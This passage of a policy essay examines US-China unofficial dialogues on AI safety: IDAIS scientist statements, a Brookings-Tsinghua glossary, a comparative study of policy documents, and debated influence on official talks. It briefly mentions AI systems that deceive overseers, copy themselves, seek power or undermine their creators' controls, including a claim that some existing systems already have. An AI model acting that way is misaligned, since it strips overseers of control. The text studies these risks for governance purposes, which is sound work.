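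The American glossary now defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself. It also defines "existential risk" as an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or something close to it, so this definition could confuse Americans as well as Chinese.

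The discussions also exposed a disagreement about artificial general intelligence. Ryan Hass noticed that the Chinese experts were more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the Chinese team, doubted in January 2025 that the current technical path would lead there. His colleague Dong Ting gave a financial reason, saying that Chinese start-ups have less patient investors than American ones and need products that sell quickly. But Xiao said Chinese scientists were fiercely divided. The experts' scepticism makes it a little more believable that the officials in Geneva sincerely thought the danger was remote.

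More recently, the participants have written about how AI could start a military crisis. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides such a crisis into four phases: a system fails or a government uses it provocatively, the system acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds. Governments would have to decide which causes to tackle first, but Sisson admits they have no reliable way to decide because nobody can estimate the probabilities.

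Kahl's reply to Sisson is more practical. Among other things, he proposes that the two militaries notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled drone swarms, require a human to authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime, and promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. He warns that verification would be difficult because an outsider can't easily tell whether a drone contains AI software. No published US-China agreement includes any of these three proposals.

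Xiao said in January 2025 that the dialogue had met its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. She also said that political tension had limited its progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. Both statements are believable, but the experts could achieve those aims without changing any government's policy.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

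The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the non-profit Safe AI Forum, bring together leading computer scientists and some governance experts. Every meeting has produced a joint statement. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, have signed all five. Yao and Bengio have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

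The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* for the first four meetings and on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) for the fifth. The spending target comes from the excerpts in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024).

| Meeting | Some of the other signatories | Main demands |
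|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Zhang Ya-Qin (Tsinghua), Max Tegmark (MIT) | Coordinated global action; developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety |
| Beijing, 10-11 March 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto), Fu Ying, Zhang Peng (head of Zhipu AI) | No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
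| Venice, 5-8 September 2024 | Hinton, Fu, Mary Robinson (former president of Ireland) | International emergency agreements; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22-25 July 2025 | Hinton, Fu, Wei Kai (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | Testing before and after release; red lines that an international body can verify; systems that are safe by design |
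| London, 2026 | Zhang Ya-Qin | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; stronger safeguards on frontier models |

The warnings have become more immediate. In the first statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists wrote that future systems might escape human control. In Shanghai they wrote that some existing systems had already shown that they could and would undermine their creators' controls. In London they predicted that, within a year, people with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now.

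Few of the people who would have to carry out these demands have signed them. The published lists for the first four meetings don't identify anyone as an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta, and Bowman is the only signatory they list from a leading American developer. Chinese companies are better represented, with signatures from senior people at Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun. No leading developer is known to have adopted the one-third spending target.

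### Companies and mediators

American companies have also met Chinese experts privately. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the two meetings. The participants are not known to have published a statement, so it is hard to judge how useful the meetings were, but they included American developers of the kind mostly missing from IDAIS.

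Another mediation organisation, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, published a draft code of conduct for military AI in 2021 after consulting Chinese, American and other experts for about two years. Neither the Chinese nor the US government is known to have adopted it.

### Where Chinese and American documents agree

Organisers have to choose topics on which the two sides have enough in common for a useful conversation. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looks for such topics by comparing what governments and companies in the two countries write for readers at home.

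The researchers collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. These included regulations, technical standards, draft laws by Chinese scholars, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. They left out international declarations because governments write those for foreigners. They read the texts in the original languages and labelled 430 passages, 241 Chinese and 189 American, by the risk or governance method each discussed. They adapted their categories from AGORA, a database of AI policy documents at Georgetown University.

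Two of the researchers then separately graded how far the two countries' documents agreed on each topic, and discussed any differences in their grades until they reached a consensus. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it partly agreed but had important differences, and "weak" that most of it differed.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
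| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot projects |

The strongest agreement on risks was about ordinary product safety. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was graded "moderate", but the two countries' documents treated them very differently. Both mentioned chemical weapons and malware. A Chinese state-linked benchmark listed hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, so a developer can pass it by making its model refuse certain questions. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the danger instead depended on how much a model adds to what a would-be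 weapon maker could already do with the internet, which specialists have to measure.

A Chinese standards committee named chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard in 2024 and removed them from a later draft. In Geneva, the Americans raised the danger of AI that copies itself or evades human control. The researchers found some Chinese concern about this danger, but far more in the American documents.

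Documents from both countries did show concern about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore recommend that the governments discuss how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. They would leave product safety to technical standards bodies. Track-two groups could compare newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power or using AI to test other AI.

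A serious weakness of the study is that 161 of its 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently different readers would mark the same passages. As they admit, agreement on paper doesn't show where talks would be most valuable. Governments might learn more from discussing something they disagree about. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, so he has some interest in finding that dialogue is promising, though the study reports weak overlap on six topics.

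### Did the nuclear statement start in track two?

The most important claim of influence concerns Biden and Xi's statement in Lima on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams already agreed that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use them. The report came out seven months before Lima, so the organisers did not invent the connection afterwards. In January 2025 Kahl said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest went further and traced the progress to the publication of the glossary.

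Forrest's version doesn't fit the dates. The teams published the glossary on 30 August 2024, after officials had been negotiating the sentence for at least nine months. Kahl's version is more plausible, but the principle had been American policy since at least 2022, when he was the Pentagon's policy chief. The American experts may have brought their government's existing position into the dialogue.

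The dialogue could still have helped in Beijing. Chinese experts who had discussed the principle with Americans for years were well placed to tell officials that it wasn't a trap, but no Chinese official has said that they did. Sullivan's essay on AI diplomacy describes the negotiation and praises track two, but doesn't connect track two to Lima. Sullivan has a reason to credit his own diplomats, so the omission is not conclusive. The documents show only that experts from both countries agreed on the principle before their presidents announced it. The organisers believe that the experts influenced the presidents.

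### Geneva, loss of control and the 2026 dialogue

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams said in April 2024 that they had worked quietly partly to give their governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. They also suggested topics for the coming official talks, including AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens, and deepfake videos in elections. None of these topics appears in either government's readout of the Geneva meeting. The officials who have described the preparations for Geneva haven't publicly credited the dialogue either.

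The scientists' meeting in Beijing that March is a better test. According to IDAIS, senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the red lines the scientists presented. Two months later, Americans in Geneva found that Chinese officials regarded runaway AI as an academic subject. The scientists may have met different officials, or the officials they met may just have been polite to famous visitors. Either way, the enthusiasm does not seem to have reached the Chinese delegation in Geneva.

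Zhang Peng's signature is more suggestive. He signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and in May his company, Zhipu, signed the voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit. Meeting the scientists may have made him more willing to sign there. But a company that wanted foreign customers had other reasons to sign, and no public document links the two decisions.

Chinese leaders have since begun to speak more like the scientists. Xiao points out that Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his Shanghai speech in July 2026 to AI safety and called for early warning, emergency response and permanent human control. The Venice statement had called for emergency preparations two years earlier. But Claude Mythos had alarmed officials in both capitals by the time Xi spoke, which is a simpler explanation for the change in language.

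The same problem affects claims about the official dialogue that began in 2026. The dialogue covers testing and non-state actors, as Siddiqui and colleagues had recommended, and its incident channel resembles the emergency agreements the scientists wanted. But the officials who described the restart attributed it to Mythos. The experts' more recent proposals mostly came too late to have prompted it. On 3 September, for example, Xiao recommended emergency contact points between government agencies, months after the two governments had begun to discuss an emergency channel.

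The only well-documented link between the unofficial dialogues and the official talks is a small one. Before the September 2026 summit, Craig Mundie, the co-chair of one such dialogue, asked Chinese officials for their views on the American proposals. The Reuters report on this doesn't show that the proposals came from his group or that the officials' answers changed them.

Influence of this kind can take years to become visible. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences of Western and Soviet scientists, which it credits with helping to bring about several arms control treaties. The first Pugwash conference took place in 1957, and the superpowers signed the treaty limiting missile defences in 1972. The Berggruen Institute co-hosted the Venice meeting, but the comparison is still a fair reason not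 to call IDAIS a failure after three years.

### Objections to track two

One objection is that the Chinese participants are too close to the state. Tsinghua is a state university, Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister, and Wei Kai's academy works under the industry ministry. But Lu insisted in January 2025 that his views were personal, and the Chinese participants' disagreement about artificial general intelligence suggests that they don't all repeat one official line. Their closeness to the government is also part of their value, because experts can't take ideas to Beijing if nobody there listens to them. Kahl and Hass have also served in American governments.

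More seriously, the exchange may be uneven. Schneider said the Americans could cite their government's published policies on military AI, while the Chinese military had yet to publish comparable ones. The Americans may therefore have explained more than they learned.

Another objection is that no participant can commit a government to anything. In the Brookings podcast, David Edelman accepts this and compares track two to the UN expert groups on cybersecurity in which he took part. Governments could adopt some of those groups' conclusions or none. The comparison is a little generous to track two, because governments choose the members of the UN groups and have more reason to take their conclusions seriously.

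Talks can also leak sensitive information. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn that participants might spread information about how to build systems with offensive uses, or unintentionally reveal how capable their country's systems already are. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have reduced both risks by relying largely on published definitions and invented scenarios. Kahl similarly proposes that the militaries exchange their testing principles and procedures, but not their code. These precautions seem sensible, though they limit how much the experts can learn about real systems.

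Xiao worries about the opposite problem, that experts will say too little. She writes that researchers need to be able to disagree openly without fearing that taking part will make future travel harder or harm their employers. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

Sceptics also suspect that the participants talk for the sake of talking, which Edelman says nobody wants. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have made some progress, moving from defining weapons to proposing specific measures such as notices of drone exercises. After 14 rounds, though, the organisers have not said which of these measures, if any, either government has considered.

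Sullivan thinks track-two talks are valuable and should continue, but can't replace direct talks between governments, even if those are modest at first. Xiao, who takes part in track-two talks, reaches a similar conclusion. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the power to make policy and manage a crisis. An engineer may know how to stop a runaway agent, but can't promise that Washington will warn Beijing about it. She wants governments to build their own expertise and create more systematic channels between policymakers and technical experts.
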